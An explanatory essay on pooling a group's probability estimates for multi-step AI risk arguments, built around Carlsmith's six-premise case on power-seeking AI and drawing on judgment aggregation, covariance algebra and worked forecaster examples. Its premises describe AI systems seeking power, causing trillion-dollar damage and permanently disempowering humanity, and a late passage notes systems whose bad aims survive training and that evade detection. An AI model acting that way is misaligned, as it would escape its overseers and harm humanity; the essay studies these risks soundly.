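# Combining a group's estimates of multi-step AI risk: pooling the premises or pooling the conclusions

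## The question, and the two ways to combine a group's estimates

Some estimates of the risk from advanced AI divide the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. When several people work through the same steps, the group can reach a single figure by combining the answers to each step and then multiplying, or by letting each person multiply their own answers and then combining the results. In 2023 a panel of superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) assessed one such argument for the firm Good Judgment. The median of their overall figures was about 1%, while their median answers to the separate steps multiply to about 0.2%.

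### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises, or steps, that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. By that term he means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

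The condition is what makes the multiplication legitimate. The conditional probability of B given A, which mathematicians write P(B | A), is the probability of B within the cases where A holds. For two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

and the same step repeats for as many claims as the argument has:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

This is the chain rule, which is easiest to see by counting. We start with 1,000 possible futures, equally likely as far as anyone can tell, and at each step we cross out the ones in which the next premise fails.

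| Premise, supposing all earlier ones true | Carlsmith's 2021 value | Futures left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks conferring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what holding power over people would achieve | 65% | 650 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 520 |
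| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet look attractive enough to deploy | 40% | 208 |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

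Fifty-one futures in a thousand is about 5%, the total in Carlsmith's report. He raised that total to above 10% in a note of May 2022, so the values in the table are now useful mainly as a worked example. Many other people have since given their own estimates for the same questions.

The chain rule does not require the premises to be independent, because the conditional probabilities account for any connection between them. Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of harm. On these numbers, his unconditional probability for the same event is 54 in 1,000. A respondent who forgets the condition will give a much smaller number than the conditional one, and the product will then count the same doubts several times.

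Carlsmith was wary of the exercise for this reason among others. People may fail to imagine properly what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, in which case every added premise lowers the total. Splitting a claim into many steps can therefore produce too low a probability, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith took the objection seriously but pointed out that an argument with only one or two premises can cause the opposite error by hiding how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he rebuilt his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%. He did not think the check proved much, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

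Even with careful conditioning, the product covers only the futures in which all six premises hold. Power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe if a premise failed. For example, someone might build it out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

His figures were also unstable. With low and high settings for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about lately. When readers challenged him in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that announced the report, Carlsmith (2021) lowered the bottom of the range to 0.1%. One reader found it odd to be about 95% confident that no such disaster would occur. Carlsmith answered that separate numbers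 let people agree or disagree in more detail than an overall estimate does, which is a large part of the reason for asking a whole group to estimate the same six premises.

### Two procedures and three rules

Suppose each member of a group has estimated a probability for each premise. Premise-based pooling combines the members' estimates for each premise into one value, then multiplies the combined values. Conclusion-based pooling combines the members' probabilities for the conclusion.

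A person's overall estimate can come from multiplying the probabilities they give the premises or from asking them for it directly. The two results can differ, because few people check that their direct estimate equals the product. So when a panel's median overall estimate differs from the product of its premise medians, part of the gap may come from the order of pooling and multiplying, and part from people whose direct estimates differ from the product of their own premise probabilities. Separating these two causes requires each person's individual estimates.

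Either procedure needs a rule for turning several probabilities into one. The arithmetic mean adds them and divides by their number. Statisticians call this linear pooling, and they often give some people's estimates more weight than others'. The median is the middle value, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of people is even. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n people, takes the n-th root, and converts the result G back into a probability, G/(1 + G).

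If three people give an event probabilities of 1%, 5% and 50%, the arithmetic mean is 18.7%, most of which comes from the 50% answer. The median is 5%, and would stay there if the highest answer rose to 99%. To find the geometric mean of odds, we convert the answers to odds of 1/99, 1/19 and 1, multiply them to get 1/1,881, and take the cube root, which is about 0.081. This gives a pooled probability of 7.5%. Because this method depends on ratios, changing an answer from 1% to 0.1% affects the result considerably, but it barely changes the arithmetic mean. A drawback is that one answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled probability 0%, provided nobody answers 100%.

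*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews linear pooling, geometric pooling (the geometric mean of the probabilities) and multiplicative pooling (their product). For a single yes-or-no claim, geometric pooling gives the same answer as the geometric mean of odds once the pooled probabilities for "yes" and "no" are rescaled to add up to one.

### A court with two verdicts

The conflict between premises and conclusions predates estimates of AI risk and first drew sustained attention as a problem about judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) asked whether a panel of judges who each have a consistent and coherent view of the law will decide cases consistently and coherently. The example that grew out of their work concerns breach of contract. Under legal doctrine, the defendant is liable if and only if a contract bound him not to do something and he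 did it. Three judges see the case as follows.

| | Bound by contract? | Did the act? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly from their own premises, but the verdict depends on the voting procedure. If the court votes directly on liability, the defendant wins two to one. If it votes on the contract and then on the act, each premise passes two to one, and doctrine obliges the court to find him liable.

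Kornhauser named this the doctrinal paradox in 1992. According to List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009), Vacca had published a similar example in 1921, though scholars noticed it only much later. List calls the two ways of voting the premise-based and conclusion-based rules. The two ways of pooling probabilities come directly from these rules.

*Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) moves the problem from the courtroom to a company whose worker-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious and the protection would be effective. Their votes can fall exactly as the judges' did, even though no legal doctrine is involved. The philosopher Philip Pettit therefore preferred the word "discursive", because the difficulty threatens any group that tries to base its judgments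 on reasons. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because nothing here is strictly paradoxical. The group must either follow its members on the conclusion and contradict the premises it has endorsed, or follow them on the premises and adopt a conclusion that most of them reject.

The conflict arises because the majorities for the two premises only partly overlap. Two of the three judges accept the contract premise and two accept the act premise, but only one accepts both. Such conflicts arise more easily when there are more premises. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, add a third question to the workplace case, whether the employees can bear the loss of pay, and have each of the three workers reject a different premise. Each premise then has a two-thirds majority, but no worker accepts the conclusion. In an argument with six steps, the conflict can arise more easily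 still.

The jurists had seen a hard choice between two voting procedures. List and Pettit saw a deeper problem, which is that majority voting on every question can give a group inconsistent views even when each member's views are consistent. They went on to prove an impossibility theorem covering a wider class of procedures. A group that wants consistency can accept the conclusion that follows from its votes on the premises, or it can keep its vote on the conclusion and give up one of the premises.

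### From votes to probabilities

List and Pettit consider all-or-nothing judgments and treat the pooling of degrees of confidence as a separate task. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) presents a version of the premise-based idea for probabilities, in which a group first pools its probabilities for "basic" events and then uses the results to constrain those for "derivative" events. Still, the court's lesson applies only partly to probabilities, and a small change to the example shows where it holds.

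Replace each "yes" on a premise with 90% and each "no" with 10%, and let every judge treat the contract and the act as independent, so that the conditional value for the second premise equals the unconditional one. Judge 1 then puts liability at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Judges 2 and 3 put it at 9%. The three pooling rules give these results:

| Rule | Each premise, pooled | Liability, pooling premises first | Liability, pooling conclusions |
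|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63% | 40% | 33% |
| Median | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 68% | 46% | 26% |

The two procedures disagree under every rule, but the size of the gap varies widely. With medians, the two results differ by a factor of nine and closely match the court's two verdicts, because a median, much like a majority vote, follows the middle member of the group and ignores how far away the others are. With the arithmetic mean, the results differ by only seven percentage points. The choice of rule matters when reading the superforecaster figures, because both the 1% and the 0.2% are based on medians.

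Whether the contradiction also survives depends on how the group states its premises. A court cannot coherently accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows from them. But a single person could coherently believe that the contract is 63% likely, the act 63% likely and the two together 33% likely, so arithmetic means of unconditional probabilities need not contradict each other. That person would have to believe that the act is less likely if there was a contract, though each judge thinks the two questions are unconnected. Carlsmith's premises don't allow even this, because each one after the first is conditional on all those before it, and the chain rule therefore fixes the total as their product. If a group publishes a pooled value for each conditional premise and a pooled value for "all six are true" that differs from their product, no one could coherently hold all of those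 estimates.

The legal and political reasons for preferring one procedure transfer less well. Pettit wanted groups to apply the discipline of reason collectively where they can, a view he drew from a republican theory of democracy. Critics have challenged that argument. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia prefers the bistro's food and Lisa prefers the ribs. Jane also thinks the ribs are better but chooses the bistro because it is closer. A vote on reasons would make quality the test, find the rib restaurant superior, and send everyone there even though two of the three chose the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that a group adding up preferences should consider what people want and ignore their reasons. They contrast preferences with judgments, which are held to a standard outside the person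 who makes them.

A probability of AI catastrophe is a judgment in this sense. Nobody is entitled to a particular value for it, and a group has no duty to honour its members' answers for their own sake. Fairness and accountability, which were central to much of the debate about courts and legislatures, therefore matter less here, and a procedure should be judged mainly by whether it brings the group's figure closer to the truth. The sixth premise fits this description least well, because it depends partly on what makes a future valuable.

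Strategic answering also works differently with votes than with averages. List notes that under the premise-based rule, Judge 3 could get a "not liable" verdict by pretending to believe that the defendant never did the act. If the judges vote only on liability, a judge who wants "not liable" can do no better than vote for it. But when a group averages probabilities, a forecaster who wants a lower group mean can get one under either rule, by understating the probability of a premise or of the conclusion.

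Finally, in the court, voting on each premise can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse, because a majority that accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise. With probabilities, pooling the premises first can either raise or lower the result. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two premises 90% and another gives each 10%. Their estimates for the conclusion are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Pooling the premises first gives 50% for each premise and only 25% for the conclusion.

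## Why averaging products differs from multiplying averages

The two results in the last example, 41% and 25%, differ because one forecaster gave both high answers and the other gave both low ones. An exact rule for this difference follows from a little algebra and holds for any number of forecasters, as long as the group uses arithmetic means.

### The covariance identity

Let p be a forecaster's probability for the first premise, and q the same person's probability for the second premise supposing the first is true. By the chain rule, that person's probability for the conclusion is pq. Now write each answer as the group's mean plus a personal deviation, so that p = mean(p) + a and q = mean(q) + b. Multiplying the two gives

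pq = mean(p) × mean(q) + mean(p) × b + mean(q) × a + ab.

The next step is to average this over everyone in the group. Deviations from a mean always average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear, leaving

mean(pq) = mean(p) × mean(q) + mean(ab).

The left side gives the result of conclusion-based pooling, and the first term on the right gives the result of premise-based pooling. The last term, mean(ab), is the covariance of p and q. It is positive when people with above-average estimates for one premise tend to have above-average estimates for the other, and negative when they tend to have below-average ones.

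In the example, the worried forecaster (90% on both premises) is 0.4 above the mean on each, and the calm one (10% on both) is 0.4 below. Multiplying each forecaster's two deviations gives 0.16 in both cases, so the covariance is 0.16. Adding this to the product of the averages, 0.25, gives the average of the products, 0.41. Anyone checking this in a spreadsheet needs the population covariance, which divides by the number of people. The sample covariance divides by one less and would give 0.32.

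The identity also explains why the arithmetic means for the three judges in the previous section were 40% by premise and 33% by conclusion. Only one judge was above average on both premises. The other two were above average on one and well below on the other, so the covariance between the estimates of the two premises is negative, at about −0.07.

This covariance measures how forecasters' estimates for the two premises vary together across the group. It can be large even when every forecaster thinks the premises are independent, and any dependence a forecaster sees is already included in that person's q.

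For two people the covariance takes a simpler form. The philosophers Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, prove a theorem about averaging by way of the expression

λ(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂),

where λ is the first person's weight and 1 − λ the second's. With equal weights, the gap is a quarter of their disagreement on one premise times their disagreement on the other. If two people agree on either premise, the order of pooling and multiplying makes no difference, however far apart they are on the other one.

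In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Bill and Sue estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads and the chance of rain. Bill gives 25% and 70%, Sue gives 60% and 40%, and both think the coin and the weather are unrelated. Bill's probability for heads and rain together is therefore 17.5% and Sue's is 24%, for an average of 20.75%. Multiplying their average for heads by their average for rain instead gives 23.375%.

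The difference is under three percentage points, but if Bill and Sue accepted both figures as fair prices, a bookmaker could guarantee them a loss. The bookmaker could buy four bets from them, each paying $1,000 on one of the four combinations of coin and weather, at the lower of the two prices each time. The four prices add up to $947.50, and exactly one bet must pay out $1,000, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens. A group can defend using either procedure, but not switching between them from one question to the next.

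How much a given covariance matters depends on the size of the probabilities. Suppose answers to each of two premises have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or two percentage points. If the mean answer to each premise is 80%, premise-based pooling gives 64% and conclusion-based pooling gives 66%, a difference few people would care about. If the mean answers are 20%, the two methods give 4% and 6%, so the conclusion-based estimate is 50% higher.

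Longer arguments repeat the calculation. With a third premise r, we treat pq as a single quantity and apply the identity again:

mean(pqr) = mean(pq) × mean(r) + covariance of pq and r.

An argument with six premises therefore has five covariances, each between the product of the premises so far and the next premise. Checking the premises only in pairs can miss some of this covariance. Suppose four forecasters assign three premises the probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Every pair of premises has a covariance of exactly zero, so someone reading a table of correlations might expect the two methods to agree. Yet the average of the four products is 18.9%, and the product of the three averages is 12.5%.

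### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose instead that the two forecasters are an engineer and an economist. The engineer is 90% confident that a dangerous kind of system will become possible, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone would deploy it if it did. The economist sees a 10% chance that the system will become possible and a 90% chance that someone would deploy it if it did. Both put the conclusion at 9%. The group's mean for each premise is 50%, so premise-based pooling gives 25%. The covariance is now −0.16.

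The difference remains whether the group uses the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. All three give 9% for two answers of 9%, and 50% for answers of 90% and 10%.

This is the discursive dilemma in probabilities. In List and Pettit's three-question version of the workplace case, each worker rejects a different premise. If we turn their votes into probabilities as we did for the judges, every worker gives the conclusion 8.1%. Multiplying the mean answers to the three premises gives 25%, and multiplying the medians gives 73%, because the median answer to every premise is 90%. The engineer and the economist show the same pattern in a smaller group, except that their opinions are evenly split instead of forming majorities.

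Dietrich and List give a reason why a group might reject a figure that all its members share. They argue that a consensus on a claim built out of simpler claims can be "spurious", an idea they credit to Mongin, because people may agree on the claim without agreeing on anything that supports it. The engineer and the economist are in this position, since each reaches 9% through a doubt that the other thinks mistaken.

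Their joint estimate should depend on who is right about each premise. If each is right about the premise they doubt, the conclusion has a probability of 10% × 10%, or 1%. If each is right about the premise they expect to hold, the probability is 90% × 90%, or 81%. If either person is right about both premises, it is 9%. Premise-based pooling amounts to giving these four possibilities equal weight, since 1%, 81%, 9% and 9% average 25%. Conclusion-based pooling counts only the two cases in which one person is right about both premises.

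The 25% figure assumes that being right about one premise is no sign of being right about the other, which the group may have no reason to believe. Both members also think 25% is far too high, and either would willingly bet against the conclusion at those odds. The 9% figure does not reflect their disagreement about every premise. If the engineer understands the technology and the economist understands the market, the group has good grounds for a figure well above 9%.

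### How people's first answers weight their second

In the voting version of the problem, conclusion-based pooling has a further drawback. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that it always leaves the group without a collective view on the premises, since the members vote only on the conclusion. A group that works with probabilities can fill this gap by averaging each person's whole joint distribution, meaning the probabilities they give to every way the premises could turn out. For the worried and calm forecasters, three outcomes are enough:

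| Outcome | Worried forecaster | Calm forecaster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 81% | 1% | 41% |
| First true, second false | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| First false | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The averaged distribution gives the conclusion a probability of 41%, the same as conclusion-based pooling, and the first premise 41% + 9% = 50%, the same as premise-based pooling. The two methods must therefore differ on the second premise. Its conditional probability in the averaged distribution is 41/50, or 82%, while the plain average of the two forecasters' estimates of it is 50%.

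Counting futures shows where the 82% comes from. Let each forecaster describe 100 equally likely futures. The worried forecaster has 90 in which the first premise comes true, and the second also comes true in 81 of those. The calm forecaster has 10 and 1. If we put the two sets together and keep only the futures in which the first premise holds, 100 remain, and 90 of them come from the worried forecaster. The general formula is

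pooled conditional = sum of (p × q) / sum of p,

which is an average of the q's in which each person's weight is proportional to their p. People who expected the first step count for more on the second. In this case the weights are 90% and 10%, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For the engineer and the economist, the same weights give 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and multiplying by the 50% for the first premise brings us back to 9%.

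The two procedures thus treat the first premise the same way but differ in how much weight they give each person on the rest. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) traces the underlying fact to Dalkey, who noted in 1975 that linear pooling does not commute with conditionalization. Averaging people's probabilities and then supposing some event to be true gives a different result from having each person suppose it before averaging, which is what premise-based pooling does.

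Elkin and Pettigrew defend the unequal weights with a horse-racing example. Daniel and Fang are equally good judges of whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that she won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. A newspaper then reports that she did win. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems natural to trust him more about today's race. Linear pooling makes this adjustment automatically, by a theorem they attribute to Raiffa (1968). It multiplies each person's old weight by the probability they gave to the event, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

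The argument also applies to a chain of AI premises. A conditional question asks us to consider futures in which the earlier steps have happened, and in those futures the people who expected these steps have forecast more accurately. A weakness of the argument is that it bases the weights only on the forecasts. The economist may know more than anyone about deployment, but gets only 10% of the weight on it because of a low answer to a question about engineering. Premise-based pooling lets a group weight each person by their knowledge of each step, because any set of values for the conditional premises is coherent. Dietrich and List show that linear pooling of whole distributions generally requires each person to have the same weight for every event, since weights that vary between events can produce probabilities that don't add up.

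### Medians and geometric means

The covariance identity holds for arithmetic means but not for medians. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises with (0.3, 0.9), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3). Their probabilities for the conclusion are 27%, 27% and 9%, so the median is 27%. The median for each premise is 30%, and 30% × 30% is 9%, so pooling the premises gives a third of the figure from pooling the conclusions. For the three judges, pooling the premises by median gave the higher figure, 81% compared with 9% from pooling the conclusions.

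The covariance is negative in both groups. If the three forecasters used arithmetic means, they would get 25% by premise and 21% by conclusion, so which procedure gives the higher figure depends on the choice of average. A gap between two medians is therefore weak evidence about covariance. The gap between the superforecasters' 1% and 0.2% is consistent with the same people tending to be pessimistic about every step, but a group like these three forecasters would produce a gap in the same direction with a negative covariance.

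The geometric mean avoids this problem. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and we can multiply numbers in any order, so averaging the products gives the same result as multiplying the averages. For the worried and calm forecasters, the geometric mean of their final estimates, 81% and 1%, is 9%. The geometric mean of their estimates for each step, 90% and 10%, is 30%, and 30% × 30% is also 9%.

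Plain geometric means are not proper probabilities, because the means for and against an event may not add up to 100%. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, three epidemiologists give polio a 20%, 60% and 70% chance of being eradicated by 2030. The geometric means are about 43.8% for eradication and 45.8% against, which add up to less than 90%. Rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 49% for eradication, the same as the geometric mean of odds. But rescaling also makes pooling by premise differ from pooling by conclusion again, since rescaling at each premise and rescaling once at the end can give different results. With the geometric mean of odds, the worried and calm forecasters get 25% by premise and 17% by conclusion, whereas with arithmetic means the conclusion-based figure was higher.

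A third option is to take geometric means over the whole joint distribution and rescale across all three outcomes in the table above. This gives the conclusion 18.75%. The second premise keeps its equally weighted value of 50%, while the first falls to 37.5%. Linear pooling of whole distributions instead preserves the first premise's value and changes the second's.

The engineer and the economist get the same 18.75%, although both said 9%. Elkin and Pettigrew found a milder case of this with two people who each give a dry day a 50% chance. Geometric pooling keeps the answer at 50% if the only options are "rain" and "no rain". If we divide rain into heavy and light, and the two people disagree about which is more likely, the pooled chance of a dry day rises to 52%.

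### Aida and Bjorn

With six premises, these effects can change a result drastically. In an online debate about a survey based on Carlsmith's premises, one commenter imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, so her probability of catastrophe is one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, so his is 94%. The commenter combined their estimates in two ways and got 47% and 0.4%.

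The 47% is the arithmetic mean of the two conclusions. The 0.4% is the geometric mean of odds of the same two conclusions. The commenter treated the geometric mean and the division into steps as though they were a single alternative to the 47%, but these are separate choices, and together they allow four results:

| Rule | Pooling the conclusions | Pooling each of the six premises |
|---|---|---|
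| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 21% |

Pooling the premises first lowers the result by a factor of about 18 under the arithmetic mean, but raises it by a factor of about 50 under the geometric mean of odds.

The arithmetic results differ so much because conclusion-based pooling is like tossing one coin to decide who is right about the whole argument, while premise-based pooling is like tossing a separate coin for each step. With one toss, Bjorn has a one-in-two chance of being right about all six steps, and half of 94% is 47%. With six tosses, that chance is only one in 64. In 50 of the 64 possible sequences, Aida and Bjorn are each right about at least two steps, so at least two of Aida's 10% answers enter the product and bring it below 1%. More than half of the 2.6% comes from the single sequence in which Bjorn wins every toss.

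The commenter thought separate tosses were unrealistic. Two people who differ this much on every step probably have different pictures of how AI will develop, and whoever has the better picture is likely to be right on many of the steps. The commenter added that if Bjorn was wrong about the first step, we should trust him less on the other five. The weighted conditional from the horse race follows the same logic. Averaging Aida's and Bjorn's joint distributions gives the first step a probability of 54.5%. Given the earlier steps, the second gets 90.8%, the third 98.1%, and each later step about 99%. Once the first two steps have happened, Aida's estimates have almost no influence, because she thought there was only a 1% chance of getting that far.

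This is a good argument against treating the six disagreements as unrelated, but a weaker one for going all the way to 47%, which requires one of the two to be right about everything. After some discussion, the commenter accepted this and said the argument had been more against complete independence than for the arithmetic mean.

The survey favored 0.4% because an arithmetic mean treats Aida's one in a million as if it were roughly 1%. It is right about the arithmetic mean, which would rise by only half a percentage point if Aida's overall estimate were 1%. The geometric mean of odds would rise from 0.4% to 29%. Whether this sensitivity is desirable depends on how seriously we take the difference between 1% and one in a million. Aida never stated the smaller number. She said 10% six times, and if she says 10% when she means "unlikely", the one in a million comes mostly from the multiplication.

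The same sensitivity explains why the order reverses in the second row of the table. For a single step, Aida's odds are 9 to 1 against and Bjorn's are 99 to 1 in favour. Bjorn's are more extreme, so the pooled value is 77%, which gives 21% after six steps. Multiplying each person's six estimates first lowers Aida's odds to one in a million, but Bjorn's only to about 16 to 1 in favour. Aida's odds are now much more extreme than Bjorn's and pull the pooled figure down to 0.4%.

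### Merging the steps

An analyst doesn't have to ask about six separate steps. They could ask Aida and Bjorn about the steps two at a time, which makes three questions, or three at a time, which makes two. If both are consistent, Aida will give each block of two steps a probability of 1%, and Bjorn will give it 98%. The pooled figure changes even though neither of them has changed their mind.

| Questions put to the group | Aida's answer to each | Bjorn's answer to each | Arithmetic means, multiplied | Geometric means of odds, multiplied |
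|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single steps | 10% | 99% | 2.6% | 21% |
| Three blocks of two | 1% | 98% | 12% | 7% |
| Two blocks of three | 0.1% | 97% | 24% | 2% |
| One block of six | 0.0001% | 94% | 47% | 0.4% |

The last row is conclusion-based pooling, which is the same as premise-based pooling when the argument has only one premise. The two procedures are therefore the ends of a single range. Premise-based pooling with six steps is an end point only because Carlsmith's list stops at six. If we split each step into two equally likely sub-steps, the arithmetic result falls from 2.6% to 0.6%. Further splitting of the same kind would bring it toward 0.1%, the geometric mean of Aida's and Bjorn's conclusions.

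A consistent person gets the same total however they divide the argument, but a group of consistent people may not. This problem is separate from the multiple-stage fallacy because it arises even when every member's own answers multiply to the total they believe.

Splitting an argument into more premises can also raise the pooled figure, even with arithmetic means. The three workers who each reject a different premise give the conclusion 8.1%. Merging two of their three premises and pooling the remaining two questions gives 21%, and pooling all three separately gives 25%. The figure rises because pooling a premise separately averages the low estimate of the worker who rejects it with the higher estimates of the two who don't.

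A group that pools premises therefore has to decide what counts as one premise. Dietrich and List concede that there is no purely formal way to decide, because any claim treated as basic can be built out of others. They suggest instead defining a premise as any claim whose collective probability ought to depend only on what people think about that claim. For an AI argument, this means separating two steps when someone's view of one is a poor guide to how far we should trust them on the other, and keeping them together when the same underlying picture drives both answers. It is safest to settle this before anyone answers, because an analyst who already has Aida's and Bjorn's answers can report 2.6%, 12%, 24% or 47% just by redrawing the boundaries between the steps.

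## How dependence between the premises changes the product

People who call the steps of an AI risk argument "correlated" may mean any of three things. The first is dependence between the premises, where, in one person's view, the truth of one premise changes the probability of another. For instance, if AI agents are hard to control in the laboratory, they will probably be hard to stop after release. The second is covariance across forecasters, which makes the average of the products differ from the product of the averages. The third is shared error, where forecasters who relied on the same evidence are all wrong in the same direction.

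Dependence between the premises affects each person's product before anyone pools anything.

### What unconditional answers leave open

The chain rule accounts for dependence as long as each answer is conditional on the earlier premises. Suppose a respondent instead judges each premise on its own, and gives A 60% and B 70%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A holds in 60 and B in 70. Both hold in at least 30, because there are only 100 futures, and in at most 60, because A holds in only 60. The probability of both is therefore between 30% and 60%. Multiplying gives 42%, which is correct if the premises are independent.

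For any number n of premises, the limits are

lowest possible value = the larger of 0 and (sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)),

highest possible value = the smallest of the probabilities.

These are the Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935. Narrowing them requires knowing something about how the premises are connected.

Carlsmith's six values show how much it matters that each is conditional on the earlier premises. As conditional probabilities, they multiply to a 5% chance that all six premises hold. If we misread them as unconditional, that chance could be anywhere from zero to 40%, the smallest of the six values. Zero is possible because the premises' chances of failing (35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%) add up to 215%, which is more than enough for at least one premise to fail in every possible future.

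The bounds are narrower when every premise is likely. Six premises at 95% each allow a total between 70% and 95%, and multiplying gives 74%. Aida, the imagined forecaster, gave all six premises 10%, which allows a total anywhere from 0 to 10%, and multiplying gives one in a million. If she overlooked the conditions, her total could be too low by a factor of up to 100,000, and no one could tell from her answers.

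### A hard world and an easy world

Premises often depend on each other because they have a common cause. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. An argument has three premises, each with a probability of 90% in the hard world and 10% in the easy one. Within each world, the premises are independent. We can count through 2,000 equally likely futures, 1,000 in each world.

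| | Hard world | Easy world | Total | Probability of the latest premise, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | |
| Premise 1 holds | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Premises 1 and 2 hold | 810 | 10 | 820 | 82% |
| All three hold | 729 | 1 | 730 | 89% |

The conclusion holds in 730 of the 2,000 futures, or 36.5%. Each premise alone has a probability of 50%, so multiplying these unconditional probabilities would give 12.5%.

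The error grows with the number of premises. With six such premises, multiplying the unconditional values gives 1.6%, while the correct figure is 26.6%, about 17 times as high. Once three premises have held, almost all the remaining futures belong to the hard world, and each further premise removes only about a tenth of them. A respondent who keeps answering 50% commits one version of the multiple-stage fallacy.

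### What conditioning asks of a respondent

To get from 50% to 82% for premise 2, a respondent first has to update the probability of the hard world, which starts at 50%. Premise 1 is nine times as likely in the hard world as in the easy one, so if premise 1 holds, the probability of the hard world rises to 90%. The respondent then averages the probability of premise 2 over the two worlds, using the new weights: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If premise 2 also holds, the probability of the hard world rises to almost 99%, and the probability of premise 3 is 89%.

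Few people would do this on paper. A rougher method is to imagine a year when all the earlier premises have come true and ask what else has probably happened by then. Carlsmith worried that respondents who find this difficult will treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

Two of his own estimates illustrate the adjustment. He put the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, at 40% given strong incentives to build such systems. In his three-premise version of the argument, which leaves out the incentives, he lowered it to 35%, because without them a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. Since he thought strong incentives 80% likely, the two figures imply a probability of only 15% without them (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%). Using 35% in the six-step product would reduce the total from 5.1% to 4.5%. This error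 is small, but a respondent can make a similar one at every step after the first.

Faster-than-expected growth in AI capabilities is a plausible common cause for several of the six premises. It makes the systems in question more likely to exist by 2070 and leaves less time to learn how to make them safe. It also shortens the time between the first "warning shots", Carlsmith's term for visible misbehaviour by weaker systems, and the arrival of much stronger systems. Carlsmith expected a good number of warning shots before any trillion-dollar disaster, which was one of his main reasons for doubting the fourth premise. He also thought such a disaster was less certain to lead to the loss of all human power if capabilities grow slowly.

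Competition between developers could link the premises too. It strengthens the incentives to build, makes developers more willing to deploy systems they don't fully trust, and makes a joint response harder when something goes wrong.

How far a respondent should adjust depends on how well the earlier premises distinguish between these possibilities. If powerful AI would probably arrive by 2070 even with slow growth, its arrival is weak evidence of fast growth. Strong incentives to build it might be weak evidence about how hard it is to control. A trillion dollars of damage from systems that their makers had tested would be strong evidence that it is hard to control.

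### When dependence lowers the total

Sometimes the truth of one premise makes the next less likely. Take an argument with two premises: AI systems cause a serious accident in the 2030s, and in the 2040s governments still let AI run power grids and banks with little supervision. Suppose the accident is 50% likely. If it happens, the chance of lax supervision is 20%, because people are alarmed. If it doesn't, the chance is 80%. Lax supervision is 50% likely overall, so multiplying the two unconditional probabilities gives 25%. The correct probability of both premises is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%.

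Warnings probably wouldn't have such a strong effect. Carlsmith thought relying on them was too optimistic. Developers might train a system to stop showing the bad behaviour without changing its aims, more capable systems would be better at avoiding detection, and some companies or states would continue anyway. He compared the problem with climate change, where the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896.

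An accident would alarm people, which would lower the probability of a later catastrophe, but it would also be evidence that AI is hard to control, which would raise that probability. A respondent has to weigh both effects and can't assume that conditioning always raises a probability.

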